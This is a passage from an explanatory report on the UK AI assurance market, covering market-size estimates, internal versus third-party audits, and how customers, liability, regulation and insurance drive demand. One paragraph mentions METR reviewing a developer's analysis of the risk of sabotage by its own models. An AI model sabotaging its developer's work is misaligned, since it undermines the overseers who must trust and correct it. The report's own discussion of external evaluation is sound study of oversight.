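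DSIT's evidence of recent growth has a similar problem. DSIT compares the 84 specialists with the 17 counted in its *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023) and concludes that the number has grown significantly in two years. But the earlier study covered the whole AI industry, whereas Frontier looked specifically for assurers and could be expected to find more. Some of the increase is surely real, since interest in AI grew enormously in those years, but how much is unknown. DSIT adds that 80% of the specialists show "growth signals", but doesn't explain what these are.

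DSIT also says that the British market is larger relative to 2023 GDP than the markets of the United States, Germany and France, but it gives no market values for those countries. American GDP is about eight times Britain's, so the US market could still be several times larger than the British one.

### How much more firms might buy

Frontier estimated that customers might spend £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion more than the market's current turnover. This gap is in turnover, so it can't be added to the £1.01 billion figure, which is GVA. If current turnover is about £2.2 billion, at the lower end of the range worked out above, customers might spend between £3.3 billion and £7.3 billion in total.

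The top of Frontier's range is nearly five times the bottom, so the estimate supports little more than the view that the market has room to grow. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* reports that interviewees thought supply lagged behind possible demand, and that both were below their potential. Because this is possible demand, the gap includes money that firms might spend only if they understood the risks.

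Frontier attributes the shortfall to four market failures. Three are the lemons problem, uncertainty about the future of AI and a lack of coordination between firms. The fourth is that a check also benefits people who didn't pay for it, as when a bias audit protects job applicants, so buyers pay for fewer checks than would be best for everyone.

### Two forecasts for 2035

In 2024 DSIT said the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. A year later the UK government said it could reach over £18.8 billion. Both figures are GVA and both start from £1.01 billion, so their growth rates are easy to compare. Over the 11 years from 2024:

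- (6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 18.5% a year
- (18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 30.5% a year

| | 2024 report | 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| GVA in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Multiple of the 2024 figure | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| GVA in 2030 at a steady rate | £2.8 billion | £5.0 billion |
| Staff in 2035 at 2024 output per worker | 81,000 | 234,000 |
| Condition | Growth continues at about the rate of the last five years | Britain addresses the barriers to widespread AI adoption |

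Frontier finished collecting data by early 2024, so some of its figures may describe 2023. Calculating growth from 2023 would lower the rates to 16.8% and 27.6%.

The lower forecast extends past growth to give a market of £6.53 billion, which DSIT says could be reached "even if many current market barriers continue to exist". Working back at 18.5% a year gives a market of about £0.43 billion in 2019. But DSIT describes Frontier's study as the first economic analysis of the market, so Frontier had no 2019 measurement to compare with and must have reconstructed the past growth. If it used the records of firms still trading in 2024, it would have missed those that had failed and overstated growth.

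The higher forecast depends on AI adoption because DSIT treats assurance as a "derivative product", meaning that companies that use more AI will need more of it checked. The barriers in this forecast are therefore mainly whatever stops companies using AI, rather than the failures Frontier found in the assurance market itself. Better accreditation alone wouldn't produce £18.8 billion, and neither would wider adoption if companies didn't check the AI they used. The government doesn't publish the calculation, so readers can't tell what share of new AI spending it expects to go on assurance.

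The government has since cut its estimate of what AI adoption could add to the economy by more than two thirds. It used to say £400 billion by 2030. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from October, the minister Kanishka Narayan traced that figure to a report on generative AI that Google had commissioned, and gave a newer central estimate of £120 billion. He called the new estimates "hugely uncertain". The answer doesn't link either figure to the £18.8 billion forecast, but that forecast assumes widespread adoption, so the lower estimate is a reason to re-examine it.

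The staffing row in the table gives another reason for doubt. The whole UK AI industry employed 86,139 people in 2024, and assurance alone would need nearly three times as many to reach the higher forecast. Assurers already struggle to find qualified staff. AI tools may let each employee do far more work, making the forecast easier to reach with fewer people, but competition could then also push down the price of an audit.

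Ministers have sometimes dropped the conditions attached to these estimates. The UK government's press release *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* said the market was "set to grow six-fold". A statement to Parliament on the day DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) came out said the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a maximum, whereas the roadmap itself treats it as a minimum by saying "over" £18.8 billion.

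### Estimates from outside the government

The 2024 count appears to be the latest official or scholarly estimate of the British AI assurance market, and there appears to be no comparable estimate for any other country. In July 2026, *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* relied on that count for Britain. For the rest of the world, it cited a market study in which global sales grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030.

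That forecast requires the market to more than double every year for seven years. Its starting point, a global market of $1.63 billion, is also incompatible with Frontier's estimate, so the two studies must be counting different things. Frontier's £1.01 billion for Britain was worth about $1.3 billion, which would be more than three quarters of the global total, and British turnover was probably larger than that entire total.

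*Assuring growth* (2024), a paper by analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, estimates that companies making AI products safer, more secure and more reliable could bring Britain over £18 billion a year by 2030. It uses the same $276 billion figure for the world. The government's £18.8 billion forecast is for 2035, and steady growth towards it would produce only £5 billion by 2030, so the similarity between the two British figures is no reason to trust either.

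Better British figures are feasible. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, another study for DSIT, measured a related market with methods it describes as experimental. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Economic Statistics* (2026) classify companies individually rather than by standard industry codes, which work poorly for activities that are new or span several industries. Measuring the AI assurance market again in this way, and separating developers' checks on their own models from sales to other companies, would show whether the third-party market is growing.

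## Choosing between internal and third-party assurance

Developers probably account for more than half of Britain's AI assurance market, and much of their work is checking their own models. This has advantages, since the engineers who built a CV tool know its weaknesses and can often fix a fault the day they find it. But they also want to ship the tool, which gives them a conflict of interest. Large organisations, especially banks, manage this conflict by dividing internal checks among teams that report to different people.

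### The three lines

The usual scheme for dividing risk management roles within a company is the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to companies that build frontier models. The first line, the people who build and sell the product, is responsible for managing its risks. The second line, usually risk, compliance and security staff, advises the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part in running the business and reports to the board of directors, not to the executives.

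AI researchers often call any check that a company runs on itself an internal audit. In corporate governance, the term covers only the third line, the audit function that is independent of management. A bias test by the engineering team is internal assurance, but it lacks that independence.

The CV tool supplier's engineers see the most, including the training data, the code and the tests that went badly. But Schuett points out that people who evaluate their own model have strong incentives to release it quickly and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. They also tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

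A compliance officer sees less of the code than the engineers do, but more of what happens outside it, such as complaints from several clients about how the tool treats career gaps. However, second-line staff like this officer mostly depend on what the engineers choose to write down, and they usually work for the same executives who set the launch date.

Internal auditors can ask to see anything, including the second line's work. They would ask whether the engineers tested the version that clients received, who read the results, and whether anyone could have stopped the launch, but they would not normally measure the bias themselves. Schuett argues for having internal auditors on the grounds that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are.

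Internal audit has several potential weaknesses. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and Schuett found few people with expertise in both AI and internal audit. Auditors can also approve a process that doesn't work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched until attackers used it.

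The second and third lines can also overlap. The IIA's *Statements of Position*, which include a new edition of the model from July 2026, allow the head of internal audit to take on second-line work if the company has suitable safeguards. *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by the risk-management software vendor Protecht, warns that safeguards won't remove every concern about auditors reviewing their own work.

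The usefulness of even a good audit report depends on the board that receives it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. At Anthropic, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Nobody yet knows how this arrangement would work in a serious dispute.

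Few AI companies have publicly promised to use internal audit for AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft had the highest score, 50%. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia very likely have internal auditors, since internal audit is standard at listed companies, but their published policies don't commit to having those auditors examine AI risk.

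A supplier with 12 employees can't have three lines of defence, but it can still ask someone who didn't build the tool to review the tests, and let that person report problems directly to the owners.

### What insiders do better

The clearest advantage of internal assurance is access. The supplier's engineers can look inside the model to find out, for example, why it ranked an applicant low. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

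Insiders also notice things that no test would look for. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* describes a study of 2,402 workplace fraud cases. Tips were the most common means of detection, almost three times as common as internal audits, the next most common. The study could only count frauds that somebody found. An engineer who has watched the CV tool mark down career gaps is in much the same position as a clerk who has seen a strange invoice, although a biased model isn't a fraud. Schuett suggests that such employees could report to internal audit, which is independent of management but can keep sensitive information inside the company.

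Engineers can also test a system faster than outsiders can. They can rerun a bias test on every new version, while an outsider must first agree a contract and learn the system. Speed matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Internal audit has little of this advantage. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit even high-risk areas once a year, and a quick review with limited assurance takes six to eight weeks.

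Engineers can repair the problems they find, but internal and third-party auditors should leave repairs to others. Otherwise, they will be checking their own work at the next audit.

### What outsiders add

A third-party assurer has no product to launch, although it may still want to please the client who pays it. It can also provide specialists whom few suppliers employ, such as occupational psychologists who know how disability affects a career history.

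The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three reasons to bring in outsiders. The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers, but its scheme works equally well for the CV tool:

- **Confirmation:** the outsider checks the supplier's own bias test, perhaps by running it again. The Forum says that repeating a test often exposes scoring errors, or results that change with small differences in wording.
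- **Robustness:** the outsider designs a different test, or deliberately tries to make the tool fail.
- **Supplementation:** the outsider helps the supplier to build or run its internal tests.

Supplementing internal assurance with outside experts gives the supplier expertise, but not an independent opinion. A supplier that hires a psychologist to help design its bias test shouldn't tell employers that a third party has checked the tool.

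Outsiders can also make comparisons that a supplier can't. An assurer that puts the same 1,000 applications through five CV tools can tell an employer which one treats disabled applicants best. Such comparisons require the same test each time, which hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors of frontier models design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare.

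The other benefit is credibility. An employer's lawyers may be as wary of a developer's own checks as the British government's focus groups were.

### Combining the two

A company can also bring outsiders into its internal audit. Gomez and colleagues compare a team of employees, a fully outsourced team, and "co-sourcing", in which an internal head of audit runs the work and hires specialists for parts of it. The table gives their ratings of the risks for a frontier developer.

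| Risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little independence or credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Too little expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| High or inflexible costs | Medium | Low | Medium |

Co-sourcing gets the best ratings in the table, but these are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They say its main drawback is the difficulty of coordinating the two groups, which the table does not include.

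Anthropic did something similar when it asked METR, an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, to review its analysis of the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to trust more of what Anthropic told it.

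The best arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. A young AI supplier could likewise hire experienced outside auditors until it can afford its own team. But an outsourced internal auditor still works for the company's board, so customers may never see its findings.

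### "Where appropriate" or by default

People disagree about whether developers of frontier and other general-purpose models should be free to make this choice. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to supplement internal work, not replace it. It suggests that a limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from having dangerous capabilities, while a model close to having them may also need tests designed by the outside assessor. But the developer usually decides how close its model is from its own tests.

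interface, a European think tank, wanted the EU to require outside assessment. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wrote while the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They proposed that every provider should need an outside assessment before deployment, unless a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. They argue that testers of general-purpose models have a lot of freedom in choosing methods, so a company that tests itself can easily bias the result. They also point out that the EU already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers.

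Their historical examples are less convincing. They cite Enron and Wirecard as failures of internal checks, but outside auditors approved both companies' accounts for years. Boeing is a better example, because the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff.

Soder and Oueslati make a stronger argument that voluntary assurance may never reach the firms that need it most, because not every customer can demand it. A car manufacturer can insist that its suppliers get certificates, but a start-up that builds a CV tool on a large company's model has to accept whatever evidence it gets.

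Both sides accept that good assessors are scarce. The Forum treats the scarcity as a reason to use them selectively, while Soder and Oueslati think guaranteed demand would attract more of them. Neither offers much evidence. The four-week rule would stop a shortage from blocking a launch, but a reluctant developer could exploit it by making little effort to find an assessor.

Since then the largest developers have moved towards outside checks, mostly on their own terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary commitment at the White House that covers outside audits and board oversight, according to the Korean journalist 유 (2026) in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans by three of them for a standards body without government oversight. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and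 Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies tried to control what outside evaluators could publish.

### What an outside check is worth

A supplier that is free to choose can estimate whether an outside check is worth the fee. The numbers in this example are invented.

The CV tool has a 10% chance of containing a serious defect. Such a defect would cost the supplier £2 million in refunds, legal fees and lost clients. Internal checks catch 60% of these defects. An outside check costs £50,000 and catches half of the rest.

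| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without any checks | 10% × £2 million | £200,000 |
| Expected loss after internal checks | 40% × £200,000 | £80,000 |
| Loss that the outside check prevents | 50% × £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Value to the supplier if a customer worth £30,000 in margin demands the check | £40,000 + £30,000 | £70,000 |

An outside check would cost the supplier £50,000 and save it £40,000 by reducing risk, so the supplier declines. If an employer will sign a contract worth £30,000 in margin only after the check, the supplier gains £20,000 by buying it, even though the tool is no more dangerous than before.

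Suppose the same defect would also cost rejected applicants £3 million in lost earnings. The outside check cuts the chance that the defect reaches them from 4% with internal checks alone to 2%, which prevents an expected £60,000 of harm (2% × £3 million) that doesn't appear in the supplier's accounts. Without the demanding customer, the supplier therefore turns down a £50,000 check that is worth £100,000 to itself and the applicants together. That total excludes the £30,000 margin, because the supplier may simply have won the contract from a competitor.

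The answer depends heavily on the assumption that internal checks catch 60% of defects, a figure most firms would have to guess. If they catch only 40%, the outside check saves the supplier £60,000 and is worth buying even without the customer. A supplier that wrongly believes its checks catch 80% will value the outside check at £20,000, so the firms that most overrate their own testing are the least likely to buy one.

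The value of a third-party check also depends on whether it tests anything new. If it mostly repeats the supplier's tests, it might catch only a tenth of the remaining defects. It would then be worth £8,000 to the supplier and £12,000 to applicants, a total well below its £50,000 price. The example leaves out the costs of fixing defects and delaying the launch, which would make either kind of check less attractive to the supplier.

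### A procedure for a firm

There is no agreed guide to which checks suit which assurers, and Partnership on AI wants policymakers to help develop one. Until then, a firm could proceed like this:

1. **List the AI systems it builds or uses, including those it has bought.** For each one, write down the worst plausible failure, who would pay for it, and who needs to believe the test results.
2. **Check every system internally first.** Someone who didn't build or choose the system should review the results. This removes the easy faults before an outsider starts charging for time. An employer that can't inspect a supplier's model can still run last year's applications through it.
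3. **Keep the check in-house if failure would be cheap, easy to reverse and felt mainly by the firm.** A tool that summarises staff meetings usually qualifies.
4. **Send the system out if a serious failure would hurt people outside the firm, an important customer wants proof, or the firm lacks expertise or an independent reviewer.** One of these is enough to get a quote. The CV tool meets the first condition and may well meet the others.
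5. **Tell the outsider which doubt to resolve.** If the firm is unsure whether it ran its bias test properly, it should ask for confirmation. If it worries about what the test can't detect, it should let the outsider choose a different method.
6. **Make one person responsible for knowing who has checked what.** This is less common than it sounds. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for coordinating assurance.
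7. **Decide when the result expires.** A new model, a new group of users or a serious complaint should trigger another internal check, and possibly another outside one.

A firm has probably kept too much assurance in-house if users keep finding faults that its tests missed, if no internal check has ever delayed a launch, or if customers repeatedly reject its evidence.

A firm can estimate the share of defects its internal checks catch by giving an outsider a version of the system that still contains the known defects, without saying what they are. If the outsider finds ten defects, six of which the firm already knew about, internal checks are catching roughly 60%. The true rate will be lower if some defects are hard for everyone to find.

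A firm should reconsider third-party assurance if the assurer spends most of the fee learning how the system works, or delivers its report after the tested version has gone out of use. If the assurer only repeats the firm's own tests and no customer asks to see the result, the firm would probably do better to spend the money on its own testing team.

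## What makes firms pay for assurance

A supplier may buy an outside check only when an important customer insists. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, traces demand for independent checks to external pressure from regulation, legal liability and market expectations. It also concludes that firms buy much less assurance than its value justifies.

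*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) describes an analysis that gives five reasons why firms hold back from buying independent assurance. Many firms don't know what can go wrong with their AI, and many of those that do have never heard of independent assurance. Rules differ between countries, so firms wait for them to settle. Developers worry about showing their models to outsiders. They also have their own testing teams, although customers and regulators give less weight to those teams' results. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, and a colleague took part in the workshop that informed the analysis.

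The first four reasons resemble those British firms and assurers have given since 2022. Better guidance wouldn't change the fifth, because it doesn't stem from ignorance or confusion. A developer with a good testing team will probably pay for a second opinion only if someone else wants one.

At a workshop in Glasgow that month, Partnership on AI asked which remedies looked most promising. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for firms whose systems have passed a check. Workshop attendees are not typical buyers of assurance, but they have reason to know what brings in clients.

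### Customers and public buyers

Customer pressure usually starts with a questionnaire. An employer's purchasing team asks the supplier of a CV-screening tool how it tested for bias, and the supplier sends its own results. The supplier hires an outside assurer only if the employer rejects those results and can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere. Once several customers ask, the audit's cost per sale falls, because a £50,000 report that satisfies ten employers costs £5,000 per contract.

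techUK reported in June 2026 that purchasing teams were beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, so this could become a large source of demand. An account of a techUK workshop on Wired-Gov suggests that buyers are still working out what to ask. It describes moves towards a minimum set of checks that an organisation of any size could carry out, and towards certificates for products as well as organisations.

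In some sectors, the buyer of an AI system orders the assurance. Imperial College London found that defence and security bodies turn to outside assurers because they lack skills or staff, want an independent test, or expect it to cost less than doing the work themselves.

Governments can apply customer pressure on a much larger scale. Partnership on AI wants them to update their purchasing rules now so that independent assurance counts in a bidder's favour, then make assurance a condition of bidding as the market matures. That order seems sensible, since an immediate requirement would shut out good bidders who couldn't find a qualified assurer.

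The UK government planned a weaker measure and then dropped it. In November 2024, DSIT announced AI Management Essentials (AIME), a free self-assessment questionnaire based on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a US risk management framework. It covered how an organisation managed its AI and did not involve testing any product. DSIT hoped to build it into government purchasing "in the medium term", so that companies selling AI to the government would have to complete it and show a basic standard of management.

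The consultation drew 65 responses. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the overwhelming majority agreed that a purchasing requirement would give firms a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also thought it could harm competition, because the questionnaire would be easier for large companies to complete than for small ones. Some suggested lighter requirements for small firms or low-value contracts. Respondents also pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers.

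On 6 February 2026, DSIT said it would not publish AIME, and so would not require it in government purchasing. It had concluded that a single questionnaire could not suit organisations of every size and role, and planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI. Respondents had mostly liked the incentive, so the plan failed largely because of the tool's design and the burden on small suppliers.

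Even if the plan had gone ahead, AIME would have created little work for third-party assurers, because suppliers could have filled in the questionnaire themselves. The audits respondents asked for would have created work, but DSIT had not proposed them. The consultation also collected opinions about an incentive nobody had tried, so it can't show how many suppliers would have changed their behaviour.

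### Investors and reputation

An investor can ask for assurance before buying a stake, or press a company it has already invested in to commission some. Railpen, a British pension investor, has published an AI governance framework for the companies in its portfolio. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) reports on a survey, run with UNESCO, of how companies govern AI. Investors receive the survey data so that they can compare companies.

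Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, would bring investors' questions about governance closer to a demand for audits. It suggests that companies tell investors how they conduct audits, who does them, how often, and whether the board signs off the results. It also covers liability and insurance costs. The draft is voluntary, and a company need only disclose what is material, meaning information that could reasonably influence an investor's decision. A company could follow the draft fully and report that its own engineers do all the checking, but investors could then at least compare it with a competitor that hires outsiders.

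techUK goes further and says that investors already require evidence of assurance before they invest. It offers no data, and Partnership on AI's own case for better disclosure is that *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*. Investor demand is probably real in some deals and absent from most.

There is stronger evidence that firms pay for assurance because they fear a scandal. The economic study for DSIT's 2024 report found that most firms buying assurance did so to protect their reputations. Presumably, a firm typically buys it after its directors read about another company's failure and ask whether the same could happen to theirs.

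Firms that worry about their reputation have more reason to check for harms that would make the news. A chatbot that insults customers is likely to be found out, but a CV tool that ranks disabled applicants slightly too low may never be, because each applicant sees only a rejection. Public registers and incident reports could make such failures easier to notice, which explains why Partnership on AI includes transparency among its remedies. Wahl adds that large companies systematically underestimate the risk to their reputations. If so, reputation could be the most common reason to buy assurance and still lead to few purchases.

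### Legal liability

Liability makes a firm pay for the losses it causes other people. In the earlier worked example, the supplier turned down an outside check because much of the benefit went to applicants. If it had to compensate them in full for their losses, it would buy the check even if no customer asked for it.

In practice, much of the loss an AI system causes never falls on its provider. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) explains that someone suing a provider must typically prove that they suffered harm, that the provider owed them a duty, and that its breach of that duty caused the harm. A job applicant who doesn't know that software ranked their CV can hardly begin to prove this. Providers of generative AI also usually disclaim liability in their contracts. That leaves liability with the business serving the customer, which has more reason to order an audit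 but may have no right to inspect the model.

In a lawsuit, an audit can help a firm show that it took reasonable care, but a report that identifies a defect also shows that the firm knew about it. A firm that expects to launch regardless of what the auditor finds may therefore prefer to have no report.

Lawmakers could offer firms legal protection in return for assurance. A Californian bill, SB 813, proposed exempting developers from some lawsuits if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models. Partnership on AI accepts that this would encourage developers to seek outside review, but doubts that a blanket exemption would share the risk fairly while evaluation methods are still immature. A person harmed by a defect that a panel had missed would bear the loss.

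### Preparing for a law or waiting for it

The prospect of regulation can persuade one firm to buy an audit and another to postpone it. In a hypothetical case, an audit costs £50,000, whether bought now or next year. If a law takes effect next year, a supplier without an acceptable audit will have to buy one then and will lose £40,000 in delayed sales. Buying now avoids £90,000 in later costs, but only if the law comes and the regulator accepts today's audit.

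| Chance that the law comes | Chance that today's audit will count | Expected saving from buying now |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | £27,000 |
| 100% | 50% | £45,000 |
| 60% | 100% | £54,000 |

Spending £50,000 on the audit is justified only in the last row. There the standard is settled, so the supplier buys the audit even though the law may never come. When the law is certain but the standard isn't settled, the supplier waits because it can't tell what the law will accept. The example ignores any other benefits of the audit, but it suggests that governments could raise demand by setting the criteria before they decide who must comply. Partnership on AI similarly notes that mandatory checks can work only where agreed standards exist.

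There is some evidence that firms seek assurance to prepare for regulation. DSIT's 2024 report cites interviews with assurers that suggest more British clients were considering the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they sought services.

The evidence that firms wait comes from those that told CDEI in 2022 that future rules might make their spending pointless, and from Wahl's description of a "wait-and-see mode". Assurers rarely hear from firms that wait, so they probably overstate how much firms prepare. None of these sources gives the number of orders before and after a law was announced, which would be the obvious way to tell whether preparing or waiting has the larger effect.

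Political change gives firms another reason to wait before buying assurance. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that laws such as the AI Act had encouraged AI assurance to some extent, but that as governments turned towards deregulation, those in the field had to consider relying on market incentives. A firm that buys assurance early because it expects strict rules may regret it if the rules get weaker.

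### How an insurer could price AI risk

Insurance could put a price on vague worries about AI. An insurer estimates how often a customer will make a claim and how large each claim will be, multiplies the two to get the expected loss, and adds something for costs and profit. If it charges less to firms whose AI has passed an independent check, the savings help cover the cost of the check.

Suppose half of all CV tools are sound and half are risky, any successful claim costs £1 million, and the insurer charges the expected loss plus 25%. These figures are again invented.

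| | Sound tool | Risky tool | Insurer can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in a year | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Expected loss | £20,000 | £100,000 | £60,000 |
| Premium | £25,000 | £125,000 | £75,000 |

Without a test to tell sound tools from risky ones, the supplier of a sound tool pays three times the premium its own risk justifies. It may go uninsured, which would leave the insurer with only the risky tools and force it to raise the premium to £125,000. Insurers call this adverse selection. It is the lemons problem with the roles reversed, because the buyer of insurance knows more than the seller. A test would save the sound tool's supplier £50,000 a year, enough to pay for the audit.

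The insurer can offer that discount only if it knows that tools passing the test produce claims at a rate of 2% a year. If the true rate is 5%, the correct premium is £62,500 and the discount shrinks to £12,500. To find out, the insurer needs records of past claims. Among 100 insured tools that passed, it would expect two claims a year at the 2% rate and five at the 5% rate, and chance could easily hide the difference. Among 1,000 tools, it would expect 20 or 50, a difference that chance is unlikely to hide.

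An insurer needs both assurance results and loss data. It uses the results to sort customers into groups and the claims to see what each group costs. Generative AI makes both harder to get. If hundreds of CV tools use the same language model, one fault could cause hundreds of claims at once, so 1,000 policies on such tools provide much less information than 1,000 policies on unrelated risks. A new version of the model can also make last year's claims a poor guide to future losses.

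Jia and colleagues, writing for the Geneva Association, an organisation of insurance companies, assessed generative AI against nine established criteria for whether a risk is insurable. The most serious problems were actuarial, including scarce loss data, very large possible losses and customers who know more than the insurer. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurance policies could require model audits, outside certification or incident reports.

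Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people involved in buying business insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. They call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution. All respondents already used generative AI at work and had recently bought insurance, and saying yes cost them nothing. Demand was higher among businesses that had suffered severe AI failures, which is consistent with adverse selection.

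### Exclusions and policies tied to tests

Until recently, many firms had some unintended insurance cover for AI losses, because policies that didn't mention AI might still pay for them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. It gave firms no reason to buy assurance, because insurers charged the same whether or not firms tested their systems.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The law firm Fenwick describes one for general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury and property damage. The definition of generative AI, as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A CV tool that writes a summary of each applicant would probably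 meet this definition, but it is less clear whether one that only produces a score would.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that she is seeing more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use the new exclusion wording. *The AI Coverage Gap*, from her firm, Lathrop GPM, reports that some insurers have gone further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever AI is involved. Neither source gives the number of policies that now contain an exclusion. In Jia and colleagues' survey, from February 2025, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI, and some of them may now be wrong.

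An insurance exclusion gives a firm more to lose from an AI failure, and so more reason to prevent one. But the exclusion applies equally to tested and untested systems, so it doesn't reward assurance as a discount would. To get that reward, a firm has to find one of the few policies that depend on an assessment. The table draws on Jia and colleagues and on Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve.

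| Seller | What the insurer looks at | What the policy covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Expert review and the model's error rate | Losses when performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Its own evaluation of the system | Legal costs and damages from errors and poor performance |
| AIUC | Certification against its AIUC-1 standard, with simulated attacks | AI liability |
| Testudo | Data on AI lawsuits | AI liability |
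| Hartford, Hiscox and others | Revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims | Professional errors by technology firms, with AI added |

Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Most firms that buy AI cover add it to an ordinary technology policy, and insurers price it much as they would for payroll software. Because nobody examines the AI, the cover gives these firms no extra reason to pay for assurance.

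### Why insurance is not a ready-made lever

Insurers have promoted safety standards in other fields, which gives some grounds for hope that they could do the same for AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, American fire insurers founded a fire protection association in 1896 to write model safety codes. The codes had no legal force, but towns adopted them because insurers graded how strictly each town enforced them and set prices accordingly. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says insurers also paid for electrical safety standards and car crash ratings.

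Those insurers could count burnt buildings and crashed cars. The broker Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current AI evaluations are neither designed nor fit for underwriting, because they measure performance in controlled tests while losses happen when systems are in use. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that the broker called for tests that use realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, repeated as models change. Proeve has seen no public demonstration that any AI test score predicts how often claims occur or how much they cost.

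Insurers can also sell cover without understanding the risk. The OECD.AI article *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* cites the heavy losses in 2008 of US insurers that had covered complex mortgage investments. They couldn't assess the products and hadn't demanded more openness from the banks. Proeve gives the example of cyber insurance. Applicants ticked a box to say they used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but by his estimate about half had not set it up properly. Insurers started to verify the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

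Verification poses risks for both customers and insurers. Customers fear that an insurer will use their test results against them when they make a claim. An insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may face a claim itself, so not testing can be safer. Proeve would put an independent body between them, as a credit rating agency stands between borrower and lender. Armilla and AIUC show why he wants this independence, since each evaluates systems it also has an interest in insuring.

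Partnership on AI similarly expects insurance to increase demand for independent assurance eventually, and recommends that insurers adjust premiums or conditions for customers who use it. But insurers need reliable tests and competent assurers before they can set those premiums, and the assurance market lacks both. If a government relied on insurance to create the market, insurers couldn't set those premiums until the market had already developed.

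Insurance would also miss some harms, even if it worked well. Partnership on AI expects it to cover mainly legal liability, so an insurer has a reason to care about the people an AI system harms only if they can win compensation. If a CV-screening tool unfairly rejects applicants and they never find out, the supplier makes no claim and pays the same premium.

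## Setting the scope and running an assessment

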